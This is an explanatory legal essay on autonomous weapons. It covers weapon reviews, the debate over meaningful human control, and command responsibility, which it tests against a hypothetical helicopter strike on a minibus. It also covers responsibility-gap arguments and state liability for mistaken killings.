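Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and does not have to publish the result.

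The United States has not joined the protocol, but Department of Defense policy requires a legal review when an armed service plans to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon, as many states have banned anti-personnel mines. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether users can direct it at a specific military target. With a conventional missile, a crew can judge the last point before each launch. If software selects the target, reviewers have to examine whether it can tell soldiers from civilians in the places where commanders will use it. They depend heavily on test data because they cannot learn this from the design.

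Arming a Black Hawk with a missile that has already passed legal review may need only a short additional review if an operator selects every target. If the helicopter's software selects targets for that missile, the combination becomes new in a legally important way.

Software updates make it difficult to know when a review is out of date. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it in a way that alters its function. Retraining the software to recognise a new type of target would be such a change, but a clearer typeface on the operator's screen normally would not.

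Many updates fall between these two. Suppose software detects 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. An update raises the detection rate to 99%, but also the false alarm rate to 3%. The table gives the expected results for an area with ten tanks.

| Area | Software | Tanks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert with 10 civilian vehicles | Original | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1% |
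| Desert with 10 civilian vehicles | Updated | 9.9 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Town with 1,000 civilian vehicles | Original | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| Town with 1,000 civilian vehicles | Updated | 9.9 | 30 | 75% |

The engineers could truthfully call the update an improvement because it finds more tanks, but in the town, three out of four vehicles it flags would be civilian. The move from the desert to the town matters even more than the update, although the software does not change. A legal review should therefore specify the places and conditions it covers, and commanders should request a new review before operating outside them.

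The Department of Defense similarly requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those officials originally considered. "Substantially" is open to interpretation. Twenty small updates, none substantial on its own, could also produce a very different weapon without triggering a new review, unless someone compares the latest version with the one officials approved.

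Pressure to review weapons faster is growing. In September 2026 Hegseth told the department that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that he later issued a corrected copy. Ten days may be plenty for a net launcher that an operator aims by hand, but for software that selects targets it would be enough only if testers had already measured the error rates in the right conditions. The 10 days do at least begin only after reviewers have the information.

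### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments want a stricter standard than the US one, usually under the name "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36, named after the rule on weapon reviews, popularised the phrase in 2013. States have not agreed on a definition, but most versions require that a person understands the weapon and the situation well enough to foresee what the weapon will attack, and can limit or stop it.

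Suppose a commander sends a munition to search 100 square kilometres for two hours and destroy any radar of a certain type. US officials could find this an appropriate level of human judgement if the commander knew the area and the weapon had performed well in tests. A supporter of meaningful human control would probably object, since the commander cannot foresee where the strike will happen or who will be near the radar. If the search lasted five minutes over an empty stretch of sea, the two standards would probably lead to the same conclusion.

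American officials argue that control is the wrong thing to measure. A pilot who drops an unguided bomb by hand controls the aircraft completely but has little control over where the bomb lands, and a guided weapon may carry out the pilot's intention much better. This is a good argument against requiring manual control, but it is less effective against requiring limits on the area, duration and kinds of target, because those limits also help a weapon do what its commander intended.

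In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, with limits on where, for how long and on what scale people may use them. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Under these rules, a Black Hawk could carry a supervised system that shoots down missiles. The rules would ban a system that fired by itself at people on the ground, whereas the US directive could allow it if senior officials approved it and lawyers found it lawful.

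Some objections to fully autonomous weapons depend on the state of the technology. NDTV reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for them. Better test results could in principle answer that objection. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calls such weapons "morally repugnant", and lower error rates would not answer an objection to letting a machine decide to kill someone.

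### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. By 2023, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, ten countries had consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding agreement there: Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten were investing heavily in military AI.

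China has supported a ban, but only on a narrow class of autonomous weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. Britain argues that existing law is enough if states apply it properly. Austria, Mexico and many others want a treaty. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to press for completing the talks with a view to future negotiations, while the United States and Russia voted against.

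In 2025, the expert group tried to combine the two standards in drafts that required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The wording could appeal to states on both sides, partly because each could interpret it in its own way.

The group's mandate required it to report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for November 2026. The conference decides by consensus, so one state can block a text that almost all the others support. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Any new treaty would bind the United States only if it joined.

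## Command responsibility for unlawful harm

When an armed aircraft kills civilians, prosecutors have to work out whether a particular person committed a crime. Command responsibility lets them charge an officer who failed to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, even if the officer neither fired nor gave the order. Other charges usually fit better when a commander sent an armed helicopter on a badly planned flight.

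### An armed version of the flight

Suppose the Army fits missiles to the helicopter in the hypothetical cargo flight and uses it in a war abroad. An infantry captain orders the delivery, and the sergeant directs it from the tablet. Near the landing field, the software flags a minibus as an enemy rocket launcher. The sergeant approves the target, and a missile destroys the minibus, killing nine civilians.

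Nine deaths do not by themselves prove a war crime. The *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the treaty that set up the court, lists two crimes that could apply: intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause incidental civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A sergeant who honestly mistook the minibus for a rocket launcher has committed neither crime. Neither applies to the unarmed cargo flight, because it did not involve an attack.

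### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

The modern doctrine of command responsibility begins with the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. American prosecutors listed 123 acts by his troops, including the killing of more than 25,000 people under a plan to massacre civilians in Batangas Province. They charged him with failing to control his troops and did not allege that he had ordered or committed any of the acts. A US military commission convicted him.

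According to the extracts in the ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita*, the US Supreme Court held in 1946 that the law of war required Yamashita to take measures within his power and appropriate in the circumstances. The Court did not weigh the evidence. In dissent, Justice Murphy objected that American forces had done everything possible to destroy Yamashita's communications and were now condemning him for losing control. *World War II Trials* calls the case the most controversial on command responsibility, partly because the military commission that tried him worded its opinion badly.

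Murphy's objection would matter again if an enemy jammed the link between the captain and the sergeant, because the captain could not then stop a strike. But if the captain expected jamming and sent an armed helicopter anyway, a court could still examine that decision, which came before the loss of contact.

States wrote command responsibility into Additional Protocol I in 1977. Under the ICRC's *Article 86* (1977), superiors can be responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches, suppress them where necessary and report them. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* treats the basic rule as customary law that also binds states outside the protocol, such as the United States,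 in both international and civil wars.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute is the most detailed version.

| Element | Yamashita | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute, for military commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Commander of the troops | Superior and subordinate | Effective command, or effective authority, and control |
| Underlying crime | Violations of the law of war | A breach of the Geneva Conventions or the protocol | A crime within the court's jurisdiction |
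| Knowledge | The charge did not specify what he knew | Knew, or had information that should have led to that conclusion | Knew, or should have known in the circumstances |
| Failure | Did not take appropriate measures within his power | Did not take all feasible measures | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities |

Article 28 also requires that the crimes happened "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise proper control. This requirement is hard to apply when the commander's only failure came after the crime, such as ignoring a report of it, because a later failure cannot have caused the crime. Judges at the court have asked lawyers how strong the causal link must be, with suggestions ranging from reasonable foreseeability to proof that the crime would not otherwise have happened.

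Commanders have wider duties than these criminal provisions cover. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* warns against confusing those duties with the provisions, since a commander can violate humanitarian law through conduct that is not a war crime under the statute.

### Control over people, and a crime by one of them

Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish crimes, whatever the formal chain of command. The captain probably has it over the sergeant. It is less clear that the aviation commander responsible for the helicopter does, because that officer may be able to ground the aircraft or override the tablet but have no authority to discipline an infantry sergeant. The doctrine requires control over the person who commits the crime, so even complete technical control of the helicopter isn't enough.

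A civilian manager can also be a superior. If a contractor's employee operates the helicopter, the manager is liable only for crimes connected with activities under the manager's effective responsibility and control. The manager must also have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, which is a more lenient test than the one for military commanders.

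Many cases about autonomous aircraft will fail for lack of an underlying crime. A helicopter has no intentions, cannot follow or disobey the law and cannot be imprisoned. The ICC has jurisdiction only over natural persons, and its statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. A machine is therefore not a subordinate, so a software error is not a subordinate's crime. The captain can be liable under the doctrine only if a human subordinate committed a crime, such as the sergeant knowingly approving a strike on civilians or a technician deliberately loading false target data.

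The knowledge element differs between the two treaties. Suppose a report that the sergeant deliberately fired at a bus last week is unread in the captain's inbox. Under the protocol, the captain already has information that should have led to the right conclusion. If the captain had told the staff not to send such reports, a prosecutor would have no report to point to. That case would be easier to prosecute under the other treaty's "should have known" standard, which an earlier chamber of the court read as a duty to seek out information.

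Automatic records make it harder for a commander to escape liability under either test, but they also make both tests harder to apply. A unit that flies 20 two-hour missions a day collects 40 hours of video, more than any captain could watch. It would be unfair to assume that the captain knew everything the video showed. But the captain could fairly be expected to read an automatic alert that a strike had hit an unapproved object, and to arrange for someone to check such alerts.

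### What a remote commander has to do

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese political party and was commander-in-chief of its armed wing. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president suppress a rebellion. According to the ICC's *Non-authoritative summary of appeal judgment* (2018), a trial chamber convicted him in March 2016 of murder, rape and pillaging by those troops, and later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

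In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), the appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority found that the trial judges had made serious errors in deciding whether he took all necessary and reasonable measures. Bemba had, among other things, set up inquiries, held a court-martial and written to a UN representative. The trial judges had found these efforts inadequate and aimed mainly at protecting his force's reputation. The majority said a commander's measures can be genuine even if he also wants to protect a reputation.

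The majority's reasoning limits what prosecutors can demand of any commander. A commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and may weigh the effect on operations and choose the least disruptive measure that can reasonably be expected to work. Judges must avoid hindsight and identify what the commander should have done in the actual circumstances, not just list measures that might have helped.

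Suppose the captain learns that the sergeant deliberately fired at a civilian truck. The captain could ground the helicopter, remove its missiles, take the sergeant off armed flights, require a second person to approve each target, or report the attack to military police. Grounding the helicopter might leave an outpost without food. Taking the sergeant off armed flights and reporting the attack would deal with the known danger and leave the unit with one fewer operator, so those two steps would probably be enough. A lecture about the laws of war probably would not be, because the sergeant has already ignored those laws and would still have the tablet.

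The captain might also order an independent investigation that turns out to be flawed. Under the ICC's reasoning, a commander isn't answerable for the flaws unless they were serious, the commander knew about them, and correcting them was both possible and within the commander's authority. If only the manufacturer can read the helicopter's logs and it refuses to help, the captain may be unable to correct the problem. An army that buys aircraft without the tools to read their logs would therefore make its commanders harder to hold to account.

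The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties Bemba faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country, where his investigators partly depended on local authorities. Judges Monageng and Hofmański dissented and would have upheld the conviction (ICC, 2018). Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* points out that the trial judges had considered his location, and warns that general distinctions based on location could let remote commanders shirk their duties. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* thinks the majority set the bar "quite low".

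The judgment can be read more narrowly than these critics fear, though they are right to worry about a general excuse for distance. Bemba's difficulties came from operating across a border with limited access to witnesses. A captain who watches live video from 70 nautical miles away and has a working command to disable the missiles is much better placed to intervene than many officers on a battlefield. If the link fails, the captain can no longer watch or stop the strike, but can still investigate it and punish the person responsible.

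### Liability for one's own acts

Prosecutors often don't need command responsibility, because an officer may be liable for his or her own actions. The statute covers people who commit a crime, order it, or help with it. An officer who sends an armed helicopter to attack a market is guilty of directing an attack against civilians, and the software is a tool in that crime, just as a rifle would be. An officer who orders a sergeant to send the helicopter is guilty of ordering the crime.

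The sergeant would be directly liable too. Obeying an order is a defence only if the sergeant had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The defence could cover an order to fire on a vehicle that the captain described as a rocket launcher, but not an order to fire on people queuing for bread, which would be manifestly unlawful.

An engineer who supplied the missile software is less likely to be criminally liable. Under the ICC's statute, someone who provides the means for a crime is liable for assisting only if they did so for the purpose of facilitating it, so selling the Army a badly tested classifier would not normally make the engineer liable.

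Recklessness is the difficult case because the statute requires intent and knowledge unless a provision sets a different standard. The person must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the court's appeal judges have read as virtual certainty. A captain who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the sergeant will hit civilians, and authorises the mission anyway, is reckless but probably does not meet that test.

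Other courts have gone further. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that a person could be guilty of ordering a crime if they were aware of a substantial likelihood that someone would commit it in carrying out the order. It also accepted recklessness as a sufficient mental state for unlawful attacks on civilians. The captain in the one-in-four case would be much more likely to be convicted there, so the choice of court can decide the outcome.

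An American captain would normally face a court-martial. The US military code has no separate article on command responsibility, so prosecutors charge American officers with ordinary offences, such as manslaughter and dereliction. Congress did write the doctrine into the law on military commissions, but those try foreign enemies. At the 1971 court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina over the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the judge told the panel it could hold Medina responsible for the killings only if he actually knew his men were killing civilians. The panel acquitted him. Under that test, an officer who carelessly failed to find out would escape this form of liability.

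The United States is not a party to the Rome Statute, but the International Criminal Court can have jurisdiction over a crime committed on a member state's territory, whatever the accused person's nationality. The court is meant to take a case only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to act, and the US government rejects its authority over Americans. A trial of the captain in The Hague is therefore legally possible but unlikely.

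### Three versions of the strike

If the sergeant sees on camera that children are boarding the minibus and approves the target anyway, the sergeant has intentionally directed an attack against civilians. The captain's liability depends on what the captain knew and did. If nothing in the sergeant's past suggested the sergeant would do this, and the captain reports the killing promptly, the captain is not liable. If the captain deletes the video to protect the unit, a prosecutor would argue that command responsibility applies because the captain failed to punish or refer the crime.

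The sergeant's guilt is less clear if the picture is blurred and the sergeant thinks the vehicle might be a minibus. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Firing despite real doubt breaks those rules. To convict the sergeant in The Hague, though, a prosecutor would have to prove the required intent, which is difficult if the sergeant was unsure what the vehicle was.

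In another version, the captain knows that the sergeant has twice failed a test in telling military vehicles from civilian ones, but has no other operator and sends the flight. The sergeant then honestly mistakes the minibus for a rocket launcher. Most people would blame the captain more than the sergeant, yet command responsibility doesn't apply, because the sergeant's honest mistake is not a war crime. The captain's decision to send the flight could still support a charge of dereliction or involuntary manslaughter under military law.

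The reason the sergeant was unfit is therefore crucial. If the captain had known that the sergeant deliberately shot at civilians, and the sergeant then deliberately attacked civilians again, every element of the doctrine could be present. A commander can face command responsibility for an operator who is likely to commit crimes, but if the operator is merely incompetent, the liability is for choosing that person.

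Finally, suppose nobody could have foreseen the failure. Testers tried the software in realistic conditions, the sergeant passed a demanding course, and the captain followed every procedure. A rare combination of low sun and a roof rack full of pipes makes the minibus look exactly like a rocket launcher, both to the software and to a careful person studying the picture. Neither the captain nor the sergeant is guilty of anything. But if the captain learns about the error and then sends the same helicopter out in low sun without a new precaution, the captain has chosen to accept a known danger.

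| What happened | Sergeant | Captain |
|---|---|---|
| The sergeant knew the passengers were civilians | Guilty of a war crime | Liable under command responsibility if the captain knew or should have known and failed to act |
| The captain knew the sergeant was unfit, and the sergeant made an honest mistake | Probably no war crime | No command responsibility, but possibly guilty of a military offence for sending the sergeant |
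| Nobody could have foreseen the error | No crime | No crime, unless the captain ignores the lesson on a later flight |

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers and campaigners see the last version as a sign that autonomous weapons will produce a responsibility gap, meaning harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

Matthias (2004) argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that we hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour because they can predict and control it. A machine that learns can change its own rules as it operates and behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control, so it would be unjust to blame them. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war and drew a moral conclusion from it.

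1. A person is responsible for a harm only if that person had enough knowledge and control to prevent it.
2. An autonomous weapon will sometimes kill people in ways that its programmers, operators and commanders could not predict or control.
3. The weapon cannot be responsible, because it is not a moral agent and nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. For some of these killings, therefore, nobody is responsible.
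5. It is wrong to fight a war with a weapon if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow considers whether to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. The programmer may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, and the commander may have given a lawful order that the weapon carried out in an unexpected way. Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame either person, and more unfair the more autonomous the weapon is.

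Human Rights Watch (2015) reached a similar conclusion on legal grounds in *Mind the Gap*. It argued that prosecutors would struggle to show that a commander knew what an unpredictable weapon was about to do, and that a commander cannot punish a machine afterwards. Government and contractor immunity would also obstruct lawsuits. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the organisation argued that victims would lose their right to a remedy under human rights law. It wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others.

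Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while people use them. The argument fits a converted Black Hawk less well if its software does not change during flight and engineers test each new version, because they can then measure how often it fails, even if they cannot predict each failure. The argument is also weaker when an operator selects the target, as the sergeant did in the minibus case. Tan places the boundary of autonomy at that judgement.

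But the sergeant only approved what the software proposed. Mysyshyn warned Congress in 2026 that an approval button does not demonstrate control, so a semi-autonomous weapon could also leave a gap in responsibility. If the sergeant had four seconds and a poor picture to go on, an investigator could identify who pressed the button and still not have found anyone who deserves the blame.

### Replies to the argument

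The most direct reply is that commanders are responsible for the decision to deploy. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argued that people remain responsible even when nobody controls a particular engagement, because someone decided to launch the weapon. A commander who sends a weapon into a place where it cannot tell civilians from soldiers is culpable for that decision, regardless of what the weapon later does.

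This reply is powerful because a commander can know an error rate without being able to predict any single error. Suppose a weapon attacks every vehicle it identifies as a tank, and wrongly identifies 3% of civilian vehicles. In a town with 1,000 civilian vehicles, the chance that it attacks at least one, assuming independent errors, is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 100%

The commander cannot know which car it will hit but can be virtually certain that it will hit some, on average 30. If the error rate is one in 10,000, the chance is

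1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

A commander who saw the 3% figure could not honestly call the deaths unforeseeable, and would find it very hard to argue that the harm was not excessive. If the figure were one in 10,000, the commander would have knowingly accepted a small risk, as commanders do with every weapon. The reply therefore closes much of the gap when testers have measured the error rate in the right conditions and the commander has seen the result. It closes less of the gap when nobody has measured the rate, although sending an untested weapon into a town would itself be reckless.

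Another reply is that blameless accidents also happen with ordinary weapons. A guidance fin can jam on a properly maintained bomb and send it into a house. Few people would conclude from this that guided bombs are immoral. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) compares autonomous weapons with other engineered products, for which a society sets a tolerable level of risk. People can be at fault for setting that level badly or failing to meet it, but there may be nobody to blame for some deaths within it.

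People using ordinary weapons also kill civilians through mistakes that prosecutors do not treat as crimes. In October 2015 the crew of a US AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The aircraft's targeting system first pointed at an empty field, and the crew then chose the hospital because it resembled the building they were looking for. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because, it said, nobody had known the building was a hospital.

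Kunduz shows that the absence of a conviction is not unique to autonomous weapons. It supports Simpson and Müller's point less strongly, since investigators did find fault. Defenders of the gap argument can also reply that scale matters, because a software fault can repeat the same mistake across a fleet in one night, while a tired crew makes it once. That is a good reason for stricter testing and for a quick way to ground every aircraft with the same software, but it does not prove that nobody is responsible for the deaths.

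Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person, such as a general, could agree in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does, as a condition of using it. This would help because the general would want to see the error rates before signing, and victims would know whom to approach.

A general can accept responsibility in advance when the consequences involve duties, careers or money. The general can resign over a failure that somebody else caused, and a government can promise to pay for it. But criminal courts normally punish people for their own fault, and a general who is not at fault does not become so by signing a document. Accepting responsibility in advance could also leave the general taking the blame for a machine, as an operator might.

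Assigning duties before the flight, as in the table for the unarmed cargo flight, is more useful. If a named officer had to check the software's error rate for the area and did not, that omission is a fault that a prosecutor or commander can point to. Many apparent gaps in responsibility would then be ordinary failures to do an assigned job. A few would remain where everyone did their job properly and the weapon still killed the wrong people.

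Whether those few cases matter depends on whether it is wrong to use a weapon when nobody can be held responsible for a death it causes. Sparrow treats responsibility as a form of respect owed to the person killed, and someone who accepts that view may find even one such case intolerable. Someone who cares mainly about how many civilians die would prefer a weapon that kills two with nobody responsible to one that kills ten with someone responsible for each death. Better engineering would make the disagreement less urgent by making deaths with nobody responsible rarer, but it wouldn't settle it.

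### Extending the doctrine to machines

Some lawyers favor extending command responsibility to autonomous weapons. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that autonomous cyber weapons are functionally similar to combatants, so commanders should answer for their violations as they do for those of troops. The same reasoning could apply to an armed semi-autonomous helicopter. A commander can in a sense train it by approving its software, and can also limit where it operates and withdraw it when it does not behave as intended.

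*A Weapon Is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) takes the opposing view. The analogy between a weapon and a subordinate fails at important points. A commander is liable for failing to enforce soldiers' own duty to obey the law, and a weapon has no such duty. A commander's duty to punish also loses its meaning when applied to a weapon, although a duty to correct the software or stop using the weapon could replace it.

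The strongest legal objection to reading "forces" to include helicopters is that ICC judges may not extend crimes by analogy and must resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. States would have to amend the statute instead, and they have been slow to agree even on what an autonomous weapon is.

If states did amend it, a new offence based on the commander's own conduct would be simpler than treating the helicopter as if it had committed a crime. It might cover a commander who recklessly deploys a weapon, or keeps using it after learning of a dangerous fault, when civilians die as a result. The offence would apply both to the captain who sent an incompetent sergeant and to the captain who ignored an error rate, and it would not depend on how autonomous the weapon was. The main risk is that commanders might refuse useful missions for fear of prosecution, so the offence should require serious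 recklessness rather than an error of judgement.

### When the state is responsible

A state can be responsible for a killing even if no individual is guilty. The statute does not affect state responsibility. Under general international law, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. This does not require proof that any soldier had a criminal state of mind, unless the particular obligation does.

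In the minibus case, the soldiers' conduct would be easy to attribute to the state. The captain and the sergeant belong to the armed forces, and the 1907 Hague Convention, which binds the United States, makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its forces, including acts that break orders. The state could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software, because its soldiers chose to use it.

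A breach is harder to establish, because international law does not make a state pay for every civilian killed in war. If the captain knowingly sent an unfit operator, the state probably failed to take the precautions that the law requires, and it is responsible even if a court-martial acquits the captain. If everyone took every feasible precaution and nobody could have foreseen the error, there may be no breach. State responsibility therefore fills the gap left when a crime is hard to prove, but it may not cover cases where nobody was at fault.

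Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, proposed expanding this route by treating serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons as "war torts", for which the state would be responsible even if no individual had acted intentionally or recklessly. States could go further and agree to pay compensation for any civilian whom an autonomous weapon kills by mistake, even if the state broke no rule. That would cover the minibus case, in which no one was to blame, and give defence ministries a financial reason to buy the better sensor.

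A state that has broken the law must stop and make full reparation for the injury, but the victims often have no practical way to make it do so. Individuals cannot bring cases to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states and needs both sides' consent. In 2012 the court held that Italy's courts had to respect Germany's immunity from claims over crimes by German forces in the Second World War. A family whose relatives died in the minibus would usually need its own government to take up the claim, and that government may depend on the United States for its defence.

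Even a successful case can take decades. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda at the International Court of Justice in 1999 over its troops' conduct in a war on Congolese territory. The court found Uganda responsible in 2005 and set compensation at $325 million in 2022. The case did not involve autonomous weapons, which could add disputes over software logs that one side keeps secret.

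States sometimes pay compensation without accepting responsibility. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had a highly automated air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. The court therefore never ruled on whether the crew should have checked what the system was showing them.
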